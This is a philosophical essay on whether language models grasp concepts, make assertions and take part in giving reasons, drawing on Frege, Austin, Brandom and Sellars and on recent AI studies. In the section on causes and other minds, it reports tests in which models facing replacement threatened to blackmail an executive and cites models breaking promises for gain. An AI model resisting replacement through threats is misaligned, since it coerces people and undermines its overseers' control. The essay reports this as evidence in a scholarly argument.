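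Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared the scores with mistakes that doctors had identified in models' medical advice. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after they allowed for differences in medical knowledge. But within a single model, being more consistent about a concept did not predict more mistakes involving it. With only ten models, the link between consistency and mistakes could easily reflect some other difference between them. Still, a thinker can be consistently wrong. Tyler Burge's patient may say every day that he has arthritis in his thigh, and his mistake does not show that he lacks the concept of arthritis.

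Testing a model on an invented concept avoids the problem that it may have read about the concept before. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, adapted an experiment in which people learn a made-up word such as "wudsy" from sets of objects. An object might be wudsy if it is blue or small but not both, or if it has the same shape as a yellow object. After each set, the learner finds out which objects were wudsy. The best earlier explanations of people's learning used programs that were given logical concepts such as "and", "or" and "not" and searched for combinations that fit the examples. Loo and colleagues found that language models matched people's behaviour at least as well as these programs, although nobody had built those concepts into the models.

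The language models also seemed to infer different rules than the programs did, so they were probably not just running the same procedure in another form. This weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, according to which a network can succeed only by implementing a symbol system. But people also make mistakes with these rules, so matching people closely does not show that a model has a firm grasp of "or".

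### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with three examples and ten new inputs per puzzle. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were ambiguous or inconsistent.

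The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the inputs. It did well on finding the centre of something (83%) and on above and below (73%), and badly on same and different (36%) and counting (33%). It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23.17%, so on about 70% of the puzzles it applied the rule correctly to some inputs and not to others. If its successes had been independent, with the same chance on every input, it would have solved all ten only about 1% of the time. It therefore seems to have grasped some rules properly and many more only partially or unreliably.

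Mondorf and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for different puzzles. The states clustered more by the operation a puzzle required, such as recolouring or removing something, than by which of the 16 concepts it was about. Two puzzles about moving objects tended to have similar states even if one was about "inside" and the other about "above". The model may therefore group the puzzles differently from the people who designed the test, but Mondorf and colleagues did not change the states to see whether the model relied on them.

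The tests covered only models whose weights are public, so that others could repeat the work, and these models are well behind the strongest systems. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles, François Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. Within a year, the best scores were many times higher. The failures of Qwen3.5-27B therefore do not show a limit on what networks can do.

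### How much inconsistency is too much

People are inconsistent too. Lake and Baroni's volunteers broke the rules of the small language in about a fifth of their answers, sometimes by treating a word for an operation as if it named another colour. People also tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion. Nobody infers from these errors that people lack the concepts involved. Evans's constraint requires only that a thinker have the conceptual resources for a thought, so errors caused by tiredness or distraction do not violate it.

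Queloz argues that a thinker need not be consistent but must at least try to be. He gives the example of a stick that looks straight out of the water and bent when half of it is under. Someone who noticed both appearances and was not at all bothered by the conflict would not be treating them as appearances of one stick. Similarly, Bernard Williams observed that if a person's beliefs change too often when nothing in the world has changed, we stop regarding them as beliefs and see them as something more like moods. For a language model, Queloz takes trying to be consistent to mean a reliable tendency to avoid contradictions and to correct them when they come to light, which does not require consciousness or desires.

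This standard is better than any fixed percentage, and researchers can test it. They could show a model two of its own conflicting answers, ask it to resolve the conflict, and then give it new cases. If the model gave up the mistaken answer and judged the new cases accordingly, it would have done what we expect of a person who has the concept. Apologising and adopting whichever answer the user seemed to prefer would not resolve the conflict.

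Some errors are stronger evidence than others that a model lacks a concept. Lake and Baroni's network did much worse with yellow than with green, although the two colours played the same part in the rules, which suggests that it had learned something narrower than the rules. Errors that increase as a problem gets longer are weaker evidence, because a thinker can have a concept and still lose track. Errors of perception are also weaker evidence. A model that calls a square a circle because it misperceives the shape may still understand what a circle is, just as a short-sighted person does.

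The grid of planets could serve as a test of this kind, with invented names and predicates. A model would learn from a short text that one planet has rings and another is hot, then answer questions about every combination of planet and predicate, in several wordings and with the names exchanged. Scattered mistakes would mean little, but if the model kept failing to understand what it would be for one particular planet to have rings, while easily understanding this for the others, it would not have a general concept of having rings.

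## Assertion by machines

Gottlob Frege distinguished between grasping a thought, judging it to be true, and asserting it. Someone can consider the idea that Venus has rings without believing it, and can believe something without telling anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, Frege regarded an assertion as the outward sign of a judgement.

Sentences with "if" show why Frege needed to distinguish expressing a thought from asserting it. An astronomer who says "If Venus is a star, it shines by its own light" doesn't assert that Venus is a star, and may be explaining why it isn't one. But the words "Venus is a star" must express the same thought there as they do alone, or nobody could combine the conditional with "Venus is a star" and conclude that Venus shines by its own light. Someone who asserts that Venus is a star adds what he called assertoric force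 to the thought.

Adding words to a sentence can't give it the force of an assertion. "It is true that Venus is a star" can follow "if", where it isn't asserted, and an actor can say "I hereby assert that Venus is a star" without asserting anything. So a reader can't tell from a model's words alone whether the model has asserted them.

J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, distinguished three kinds of act. The locutionary act is uttering words with their meanings. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as asserting, asking or warning. The perlocutionary act is producing an effect on the listener, such as convincing her. People often come to believe what a chatbot writes, but this doesn't show that the chatbot asserted it, since people also form beliefs by reading thermometers, which don't assert anything.

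### What theories of assertion require

On one account, asserting something means expressing a belief in it. But liars assert things they don't believe, so the speaker need only be able to believe or disbelieve what she says. Bernard Williams tied assertion to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes.

Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* gives another account, based on the work of P. F. Strawson, that appeals to the speaker's intentions. A speaker asserts that it is raining when she utters a sentence with that meaning and intends her listener to believe it because he recognises that intention. A woman who leaves a wet umbrella in the hall so that her husband will think it is raining doesn't meet this condition, because her plan works even if he doesn't recognise her intention. On this account, a speaker must be able to think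 about other people's beliefs and about what they take her intentions to be.

A third account defines assertion by a rule. *Making AI Intelligible* lists several candidates, including that a speaker must assert something only if it is true, only if she has warrant for it, or only if she knows it. People who break the rule still assert, just as a footballer who commits a foul is still playing football. But the rule has to apply to the speaker. A stopped clock shows the wrong time but breaks no rule, because no rule applies to it. Philosophers disagree about what brings a speaker under the rule. Some say she must understand or accept the rule, and others say that people must be able to hold her to it.

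Finally, an assertion may be the undertaking of a commitment. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, quotes a definition by the linguist Stephen Levinson, which treats an assertion as a change from one situation to another:

S is not committed to p → S is committed to the justified true belief that p

Robert Brandom develops this idea into an account of a practice in which speakers keep track of one another's commitments. Schlangen adds that breaking a commitment must be able to have consequences for the speaker.

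The belief and intention accounts make assertion depend on the speaker's mind. The rule and commitment accounts also make it depend on her standing among other speakers, which a model might lack even if it had the required beliefs and intentions.

### Descriptive functions and sanctions

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose that an asserter must produce outputs with a descriptive function, and that the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it.

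An output has a descriptive function if its purpose is to be true or informative. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that base models, which only continue text, fail this requirement, while models fine-tuned for correctness or "groundedness" may meet it. Google's 2022 chatbot *LaMDA* could consult a search system and a calculator, and its developers measured whether its answers rested on known sources or merely sounded plausible.

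Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on sanctions:

- listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to users' judgments. Butlin and Viebahn argue that chatbots fail the last condition because they have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them. To have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

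They support the condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but it doesn't assert that the room is at 20 degrees. Schlangen likewise argues that only a speaker with reasons to care for itself can be open to sanction. Users can stop using a model that gives bad answers and its developer can retrain it, but Schlangen thinks this provides accountability "only in aggregate". Retraining makes the model more accurate on average but doesn't help a user the model has already misled.

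The thermometer example shows that assertion takes more than a feedback button, but not that it requires an interest. Williams and Bayne point out that the thermometer also can't defend or explain a reading, or switch between reporting a temperature and making one up for a story. They think it would be less obvious that a thermometer with these abilities asserts nothing. Human speakers can also assert things when they have nothing to lose. A dying woman who tells a nurse where she hid her savings asserts something, although damage to her reputation can no longer hurt her. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she is still the kind of being that sanctions can hurt, but they would need to explain why that matters when no sanction is keeping her honest.

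### An intermediate status

Williams and Bayne think there is a serious case that chatbots make assertions. They accept that post-training can give a chatbot's outputs the function of being informative. They also note that chatbots appear to ask questions, give warnings, quote and pretend. When a chatbot writes that Venus has a moon, users complain if they asked a factual question but not if they asked for a story. Chatbots also often defend what they have written, explain it, avoid contradicting it in the next line, and retract it when someone shows that it is wrong.

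A tester could check whether a model keeps force separate from content, meaning that it treats the same thought differently depending on whether someone has asserted it. She could have the model write a story in which Venus has a moon, then ask how many moons Venus really has. Or she could ask it to suppose that Venus is a star, let it draw some conclusions, then change the subject and see whether it still relies on the supposition.

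Williams and Bayne consider four objections to this case: chatbots don't understand their words, they lack beliefs and intentions, they can't reason about their listeners' minds, and the norms of assertion don't bind them. They answer that the objections mostly show that chatbots have the relevant features only in part. A blind person, for example, can partly understand "red". Research with truth probes suggests that some networks have states that behave somewhat like beliefs. Eric Todd and colleagues found states that start a task, such as translating into Spanish or naming a country's capital, when researchers insert them into the network. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states play part of the role of intentions.

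"Chatting with Bots: AI, Speech Acts, and the Edge of Assertion" concludes that chatbots are proto-asserters and compares them with toddlers. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, but she may not fully understand the word, her listener or the rules of assertion.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue that nothing can be partly a speech act, because asserting and promising are not matters of degree. Both sides may be right, since a skill such as parking a car can develop gradually even if each attempt either succeeds or fails.

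The comparison with toddlers also groups very different cases together. A toddler can be hurt when people stop believing her but can't defend what she says, while a chatbot can defend its claims at length and may have nothing at stake. Williams and Bayne accept that the two have different strengths, so a listener can learn little from the label "proto-asserter" about what to rely on. It is more useful to say which features of assertion a particular system has.

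Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* predicts that current theories of assertion will turn out to be too closely modelled on human beings. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have not produced a broader theory or shown that one would be better than the existing theories.

### Speaking for someone else

Perhaps a chatbot's sentences are assertions made by someone other than the chatbot. In 2013 Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. Green and Michel describe a police department whose computer system issues traffic fines. The department endorses the system's outputs in advance, so the department, rather than the computer, fines the driver.

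The proxy account works well when somebody has agreed to take responsibility for the words. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no such person. When it tells a user that Venus has a moon, nobody at the company had thought of that claim or endorsed it. They also repeat a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads from a script asserts nothing herself, but one with more freedom makes an assertion about what the person she represents thinks, so she must have whatever abilities assertion requires. If a chatbot is like the script reader, the proxy account leaves out most of what it does, and if it is like the freer proxy, we still have to ask whether it can make assertions itself.

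In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr agrees that the proxy account fits simple assistants. A customer who orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks has a complaint against Amazon. But Löhr imagines a later version that keeps learning from its owner. If this version wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks Amazon owes her no apology, because Amazon sold her a learning system and could neither predict nor control that statement. A person who makes a false assertion owes something to the listener in particular, and here nobody seems to owe it. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots or deny that they really speak.

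Lack of control over what a chatbot says doesn't by itself free the company from responsibility. A shop is responsible for what a new sales assistant tells customers, even though the manager can't predict the assistant's sentences and expects mistakes during training. A company could accept the same responsibility for a chatbot. But a shop doesn't assert what the assistant said by refunding a misled customer, and someone can be responsible for the harm a sentence does even if nobody asserted it.

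In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes that a machine should give a verdict only if it can produce grounds that others can check and challenge. A chatbot asked whether a cabinet secretary was corrupt, for example, should answer "Undetermined" if it cannot produce such grounds. Journalists answer for their claims afterwards, through corrections, legal liability and damage to their reputations, but there may be nobody to answer for a machine's verdict. Requiring grounds in advance would make the verdict easier to contest, though Jülich accepts that it would not make anybody responsible for it.

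### Talking to a chatbot as make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that users treat a chatbot as a prop in a game of make-believe, much as a child treats a doll as a baby. The prop helps determine what the players should imagine, whatever its maker intended. A banana, for example, can serve as Brutus's dagger even if the farmer who grew it never intended that use.

Such games can teach people about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites the listener to imagine Italy as a boot and tells her where Crotone is. Similarly, a user can imagine that Siri has told her the capital of Burkina Faso and learn that it is Ouagadougou.

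Mallory also uses the idea to defend an early user of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He saw such reactions as delusional, whereas Mallory thinks the secretary was imagining a conversation.

Mallory thinks chatbots' words have no literal meaning, partly because chatbots lack communicative intentions. Someone could reject that claim and still accept that users only imagine that the chatbot is asserting something. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop, although its abilities seem closer to a speaker's.

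Make-believe also needs a willing player. If an agent emails someone who doesn't know that a machine wrote the message, the recipient believes she has received an assertion rather than imagining one. Mallory allows that some people are deluded about chatbots, and restricts the theory to the systems of 2023. The theory fits a user who opens an app and plays along better than it fits the people an agent contacts on the user's behalf.

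### Respect for the listener

Boaz Miller and Ori Freiman asked why a computer that plays an airport announcement doesn't assert that a flight is late, if a person who reads out the same announcement does. They noted that passengers learn the same thing in both cases. Almotahari (2025) replies in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that assertion at its best passes on knowledge through cooperation, which requires "discursive respect". A speaker has this respect if she gives proper weight to her listener's goal in the conversation and acts accordingly.

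Almotahari holds that people owe such respect to a partner who has it for them, since otherwise they would benefit from cooperation without doing their share. We don't owe it to language models. Almotahari infers that models don't have that respect for us, cannot cooperate in this sense, and therefore cannot assert.

The argument is too quick to infer what models can do from what we owe them. Almotahari describes respect as a disposition to weigh something when deliberating and to act on the result, and allows that an adventurer can respect the rapids of a river. A model might work out what a user needs and reliably shape its answer to fit. If that counts as respect, the model can respect users, and perhaps we owe it nothing only because it cannot benefit from our respect. A further problem is that a witness who cares nothing for anyone else, and tells the truth only to stay out of prison,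 still asserts what he tells the court. Almotahari says that reserving "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge is partly a choice of terminology, and the argument wouldn't apply to a broader use of the word.

### Causes and other minds

Tiehen's argument starts from a claim by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that no system can learn causes from correlations alone. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, provide an example. The probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. In symbols,

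P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

It doesn't follow that

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

where "do(prayer)" means that someone makes the church pray whatever the weather. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to bring later rain. The correlation fits this explanation, but it also fits the hypothesis that prayer works. Pearl concludes that a learner needs some causal assumptions to begin with, which standard networks lack.

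Tiehen then argues that understanding minds means having a theory of what mental states cause, for example that beliefs and desires together cause actions. A system with no grasp of causes would have no concept of belief. It could not intend to give anyone a belief, so it could not assert anything in Strawson's sense. Tiehen accepts that the argument may not work if asserting is only expressing a belief, since a speaker might do that without the concept of belief.

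The premise about causes is doubtful for current models. Pearl's argument applies to a learner that has only correlations, but training text also contains reports of experiments and plain statements about what causes what. People get much of their causal knowledge from the same kinds of sources. Post-training can also involve intervention, as when a model changes a program, runs it and observes the result. Coding agents do this routinely, and it is hard to see how they could finish long jobs if they couldn't distinguish a change that fixes a fault from one that merely coincides with the fix.

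That evidence is about programs rather than people. Tiehen discusses several tests of reasoning about minds, including one in which GPT-4 answered 93% of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 82% for people. These questions nested six mental states, as in "I know that you believe that I want you to imagine…" Tiehen proposes that models do well by learning how words such as "belief" and "pain" go together, which is possible because the words appear in text even though beliefs themselves are hidden.

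Tiehen thinks it would be much better evidence of theory of mind if models regularly lied or resorted to blackmail to achieve their goals, and found little sign that they did. More signs have since appeared. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites research in which models broke public promises for gain in strategic settings. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models managed the email of an invented company and learned that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Many threatened to expose him. The situations were artificial, and the models may have been following a plot familiar from fiction. But if blackmail can always be explained that way, it could never have been the evidence Tiehen says it would be. By Tiehen's own standard, the claim that models have no theory of mind now looks weak.

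### One false sentence from three systems

When a model without access to a calendar writes "The meeting is at 3 PM", *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats the sentence as an assertion that claims knowledge. The table compares a base model, a chat assistant and an agent that each produce this sentence when the meeting is really at 2 PM.

| | Base model | Chat assistant | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
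| Origin of the sentence | Continues an unfinished email | Answers a user without seeing a calendar | Misreads a calendar and emails six colleagues |
| Has the output failed in its function? | No, if the sentence was a likely continuation | Yes, if training selected for correct answers | Yes, for the same reason |
| Response to a complaint | Writes whatever is likely to come next | Withdraws the claim in that conversation | Sends a correction and records the mistake |
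| Who could have asserted it? | Nobody | The assistant, if it can assert at all | The operator, the agent, or both |

The base model's sentence is false, but there is no reason to call it a false assertion. The assistant's sentence is closer to one, because it answers a sincere question and the assistant can defend it or take it back. But an assistant without memory loses the correction when the conversation ends and may give another colleague the same wrong time an hour later.

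The proxy account works in this case because the operator gave the agent the job of announcing meetings and can withdraw the message. The six colleagues can treat the email as the operator's assertion whether or not the agent also asserted anything. If the agent sent a message that the operator had never authorised, such as a rumour about a colleague, the operator might have to apologise for it but would not have asserted it.

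Memory and a continuing role help the agent meet Butlin and Viebahn's conditions. Colleagues can track this agent's credibility instead of the average reliability of a network that serves many users. The agent can respond to its record, for example by reading a note about yesterday's mistake and checking the time zone before it writes again. The operator can require approval for future messages until that record improves. This answers part of Schlangen's complaint about accountability in aggregate, because the consequences fall on the particular system that made the mistake.

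It doesn't show that those consequences are bad for the agent. A thermometer that recorded its wrong readings would still have no interests. Losing permission to send email may prevent the agent from finishing its task, but a chess program can also be blocked from finishing its task without this being bad for the program. Better evidence of an interest would be a steady tendency to protect its credibility across many different tasks, without instructions to do so and even when this interfered with the task. The blackmail tests suggest that models sometimes act to avoid replacement, but reacting to a staged emergency is very different from caring about one's credibility. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, the agent with memory comes closer to assertion than the chatbots they discussed but still falls short. It may already qualify on an account that requires only that a speaker keep track of its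 claims, correct them and bear some consequences for them.

Memory matters even more for promises. A promise is defective if the speaker cannot carry it out, as when an assistant that has no way to start a conversation says "I'll remind you tomorrow." *Empty Commitments* applies this idea to agents, whose abilities depend on how they are deployed. The same network could make the promise properly in a system with a calendar and a timer. If the operator replaced the network overnight but kept the files, the new one could still send the reminder, so the promise seems to belong to the system rather than to the network that wrote it.

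## Giving reasons and answering for claims

Anyone who hears an assertion may ask the speaker for her reasons. If an astronomer says that Venus has no moon and a student asks how she knows, she owes him a reason. Wilfrid Sellars called this practice of justifying what one says, and being able to justify it, the space of reasons. He argued that when we say the astronomer knows that Venus has no moon, we are treating her as someone who can justify what she says, not describing what is going on in her head.

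Brandom's parrot has no such place. In Sellars's terms, it labels red things without describing them. *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* (Sambrotta, 2023) quotes Sellars's view that words describe objects only because they locate those objects "in a space of implications". Suppose a warehouse worker learns to put blue stickers on crates that rattle and yellow stickers on the rest. She may never make a mistake, but her stickers don't describe anything. Then her manager explains that the blue crates contain explosives. She sorts the crates as before, but now a blue sticker implies that she shouldn't drop the crate or store it next to the boiler. She could not have learned this without other concepts, such as fire and danger, so on Sellars's view nobody can have just one concept.

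Most of these implications depend on the meanings of particular words rather than on logical form. Anyone who understands the words can conclude from "Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is" that the Earth is farther from the Sun than Venus is. If we replaced "closer" and "farther" with the letters R and S, we could no longer tell that the inference was good. Sellars called such steps material inferences. Adding a premise about how "closer" and "farther" are related would make this one formally valid, but Sellars and Brandom think that someone who needed that premise would not yet understand the words.

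Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024), which sets out recent work by Brandom and Ulf Hlobil, writes

X, Y ⊢ Z

to mean that X and Y together are a good reason for Z. Put another way, it would be incoherent to accept X and Y while rejecting Z. In standard formal logic, a valid argument stays valid whatever premises we add, but a material inference can fail when new information comes in. A bright, steady light low in the west after sunset is a good reason to think that Venus is visible. If the light is also descending towards the airport, it is no longer a good reason.

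### Keeping score

Brandom connects these inferences with what speakers owe one another. Someone who asserts a thought commits herself to it and to whatever follows from it, even if she hasn't noticed what follows. She may be committed to the thought without being entitled to it, as a lucky guesser is.

Brandom calls two thoughts incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. He uses incompatibility to explain one kind of implication, in which p entails q if everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. For example, anything that rules out a scarf being red, such as it being green all over, also rules out it being scarlet, so "scarlet" entails "red". The reverse doesn't hold, because being crimson all over rules out being scarlet but not being red.

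Brandom takes from the philosopher David Lewis the idea that people in a conversation keep score. Each participant tracks what everyone, including herself, is committed and entitled to. No official scorer settles disagreements between them. If Ben says that Ann knows that Venus has no moon, he attributes to her both a commitment and an entitlement to that claim, and he undertakes the same commitment himself.

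The table shows how a user might score a short exchange with a model. The user's first challenge refers to a real episode in which Giovanni Cassini and several later astronomers reported a moon of Venus, and others eventually concluded that the reports were mistaken.

| Move | The model's commitments | The model's entitlements, as the user scores them |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes that Venus is the only planet without a moon | Only Venus lacks a moon. It follows that Venus has no moon and that Mercury has one | All of them, until something counts against them |
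| The user objects that Cassini reported a moon of Venus | Unchanged | In doubt |
| The model replies that later observers found no moon and that the sightings were errors, such as faint stars | The same, plus the claim about the sightings | Restored |
| The user says that Mercury has no moon either | Unchanged | Lost for "only Venus" and for Mercury having a moon, kept for the rest |
| The model withdraws "only" and accepts the point about Mercury | Venus has no moon, Mercury has no moon, the sightings were errors | All of them |

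In the first row, the model is committed to the claim that Mercury has a moon, although it wrote nothing about Mercury and perhaps had no internal state concerning it. This is the main difference between Brandom's inferential roles and the conceptual roles that other philosophers describe as patterns of cause and effect. A causal pattern includes only the conclusions a thinker tends to draw, while a score includes those she ought to draw and so can show that she has missed one.

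A good retraction is also selective. The user's point about Mercury defeats one claim but not the other, so a model that gave up both would be a bad scorekeeper. The user could test the retraction by asking how many of the eight planets have moons. The model's first claim implied seven, and the corrected one implies six. If the model apologises and then answers "seven", it is still committed to the claim it withdrew.

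The scores in the table are the user's, and she can make mistakes. If she had objected that Mars has no moon, she would have been wrong to strike out the same claim, because Mars has two. The model should then have defended itself on that point. To do so, it would have to keep its own score, and many inferentialists deny that a model can.

### Two mistakes about rules

Their denial often rests on a problem that Ludwig Wittgenstein raised about rules. A teacher trains a pupil to write out the even numbers. The pupil gets everything right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, he says that he is going on in the same way as before. Two formulas for the nth number fit everything he wrote up to 1,000:

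- f(n) = 2n
- g(n) = 2n up to n = 500, and 1,000 + 4(n − 500) after that

The teacher wants to say that the pupil was supposed to follow f. Wittgenstein asks what makes this so.

Having the instruction "add two" in mind does not settle how the pupil should continue, because he might understand it to mean "add two up to a thousand and four after that". A second instruction on how to understand the first would need interpreting in turn, and so on without end. The first mistake, which Brandom calls regulism, is to think that following a rule always consists in consulting an explicit one. Sambrotta notes that the designers of older, symbolic AI systems made a similar assumption when they tried to write down every practical skill as a set of rules. The written instructions that developers give to language models have the same problem. A model with "Do not state what you cannot support" in its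 prompt still has to apply those words to a claim about Mercury.

A second mistake, which Brandom calls regularism, is to say that the rule is whatever the pupil regularly does. The pupil's behaviour up to 1,000 fits g as well as f, and whatever he writes next will fit some formula. If the rule were the pattern in his behaviour, he could never break it, and there would be no difference between doing something correctly and merely doing it.

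Brandom holds instead that norms exist first in what people do. People treat some moves as correct and others as mistakes, and they state the rules they were applying only later, if at all. The pupil's answer of 1,004 is a mistake because of the practice he is learning to take part in. Sambrotta concludes that we can't find out whether a computer follows rules by examining its internal states, just as we can't find out whether a person does by examining their brain.

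A weak point of this alternative is its appeal to attitudes, since Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, argues that we can redescribe them as dispositions. Treating 1,004 as a mistake would then just be a tendency to frown, object and make the pupil start again. If so, Brandom has replaced a regularity in the pupil's behaviour with a regularity in everybody's, and he still can't explain how a whole community could be wrong. Brandom would reply that people can also assess these reactions, since a teacher may object when she shouldn't, and that we never reach a level of mere dispositions. But this reply makes it harder to dismiss a model on the grounds that we can describe all its behaviour as dispositions, because we could describe ours that way too.

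### The dispute among inferentialists

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that language models are on the wrong side of this distinction. Sambrotta's *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026) reports and defends its argument. A model's output may be indistinguishable from a competent speaker's, but that shows only that it fits the pattern of a speaker's output. Concluding that the model follows the rules of inference would be the error of regularism. On this view, models lack even the partial grasp of those rules that a toddler might have. They respond to norms of a completely different kind, which are statistical and concern which words occur together. Sambrotta adds that their outputs are "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody has undertaken the commitment.

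The warning about behaviour is right, but the description of what models respond to fits a base model much better than a post-trained one. When developers train a model on problems with checkable answers, they reward a correct proof even if a wrong one would have been a likelier continuation. It doesn't follow that the model recognises correctness as a standard it ought to meet, but the gap between word statistics and inference can't fully explain what models lack.

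Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, gives a different reason for excluding models, which is that only the human side of the conversation keeps score. People judge whether an output is correct and answer for its consequences, and the output has practical standing only if they take it up. On this account, making models more powerful would not change this, because undertaking a commitment depends on one's position among others who can challenge and sanction one another. Fenoglio considers research suggesting that models can partly monitor their own internal states, and replies that no behavioural evidence could show that a system has this position. Future institutions might give a system that position.

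This is partly right, since a person can have all the skills of a judge without being one. But children, unlike judges, don't get their position by appointment. As they do more of what speakers do, adults hold them to more of what they say. If abilities help give children their position as speakers, it is hard to see why evidence of abilities should be irrelevant for models. The claim that only the receiver enforces correctness is also doubtful. If a user gets the number of Mars's moons wrong and a model tells her there are two, the model is correcting her, and she is still wrong if she ignores it.

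Marchettoni (2025) takes the more permissive side in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, using Brandom's semantics to argue that an AI system belongs in the space of reasons if it can take part in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons, even if its network is extremely complex. On this view, the question is again what a system can do, though inferentialists still have to agree on what counts as playing the game and not merely producing its moves.

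In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton tries to avoid a single verdict by using the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between two kinds of representation. A fuel gauge represents the petrol in a tank because the needle moves with the level. Price calls this e-representation, for "environmental". Other things represent by their role in reasoning, which Price calls i-representation, for "inferential". For example, "The cat is on the mat" implies that something is on the mat and conflicts with "The cat is outside". Leighton argues that models' outputs are clearly i-representations, since they preserve such implications and change in response to objections.

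Whether the outputs also represent the world is more contested. Leighton proposes that a sentence does so if people are entitled to treat it as being about the world, within a practice where others can challenge it and observations can defeat it. Someone who says that a train arrives at 3 p.m. should withdraw the claim if the train has neither arrived nor been announced by 3:15. A traveller can test a chatbot's sentence in the same way by looking at the platform. So the sentence can be part of the practice even if the chatbot doesn't answer for it, and Leighton holds developers, deployers and users responsible for such sentences.

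Leighton calls this status norm-sensitivity, the ability to follow and adjust to norms through learned patterns. Models lack norm-responsibility, which requires a speaker to recognise that her claims are her own and that she is bound by them. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to reach a similar conclusion, that chatbots adapt to what users write but do not reflect on the norms they act on and change their behaviour accordingly.

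Leighton presents the gap as a difference in kind that better training won't close, but also limits the claim to current systems and says they lack an architecture for keeping commitments. These statements are hard to reconcile, because it seems engineers could build such an architecture, and if they could, the gap is at least partly an engineering problem.

### Sapience without sentience

Some of the disagreement is about whether a participant in the space of reasons must also be able to feel. Brandom distinguishes sapience, the ability to understand concepts and give reasons, from sentience, the conscious awareness that people share with other animals. A dog is sentient but, on Brandom's account, not sapient. Philosophers widely assume that sapience requires sentience. In *Sapience without sentience: an inferentialist approach to LLMs* (2026), Simonelli uses inferentialism to argue that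 it does not.

Inferentialism makes it easier than most theories of meaning do to conclude that a system could have concepts without being conscious. On this view, understanding "planet" consists in mastering what follows from calling something a planet, what counts as evidence for it and what it rules out. Experience is not part of this account, so a system that mastered the word's role would have the concept whether or not it was conscious.

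The argument is least convincing for words such as "red", since part of mastering "red" seems to be applying it to things one sees. Here it matters how strong a form of inferentialism one accepts. Brandom distinguishes three:

- weak inferentialism, on which links between claims are necessary for content;
- strong inferentialism, on which they are sufficient if we also count moves from perception to claims and from claims to action;
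- hyperinferentialism, on which links between claims are sufficient by themselves.

Brandom accepts strong inferentialism and rejects hyperinferentialism. A text-only model could meet the requirement of weak inferentialism, but it could have the full concept of red only if hyperinferentialism were true. A text-only model does better with "prime number" or "therefore", which depend much less on perception. A model that takes in photographs and operates tools can also make the moves that strong inferentialism adds, and as far as anyone can tell from those moves, it can do so without being conscious.

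Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that inferentialism suits language models partly because Brandom explains content through linguistic norms rather than mental states. To apply a theory based on speakers' intentions, we would first have to establish that models have intentions. Inferentialism has the advantage of avoiding this step, but it raises the question of whether models are subject to the norms.

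Sentience may matter for answerability. Sambrotta accepts that understanding a language requires no special inner experience, but argues that a language user must be answerable for what it says, and that we can't hold today's machines to account because they can't appreciate punishment or reward. This makes experience a condition on responsibility. Someone who agrees with Simonelli should therefore resist the claim that answerability requires suffering. The example of a company gives them some support, since a company can retract a false statement and lose its customers' trust without feeling anything. But this support is limited, because the people who run the company do have feelings.

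### Correcting a model and correcting a child

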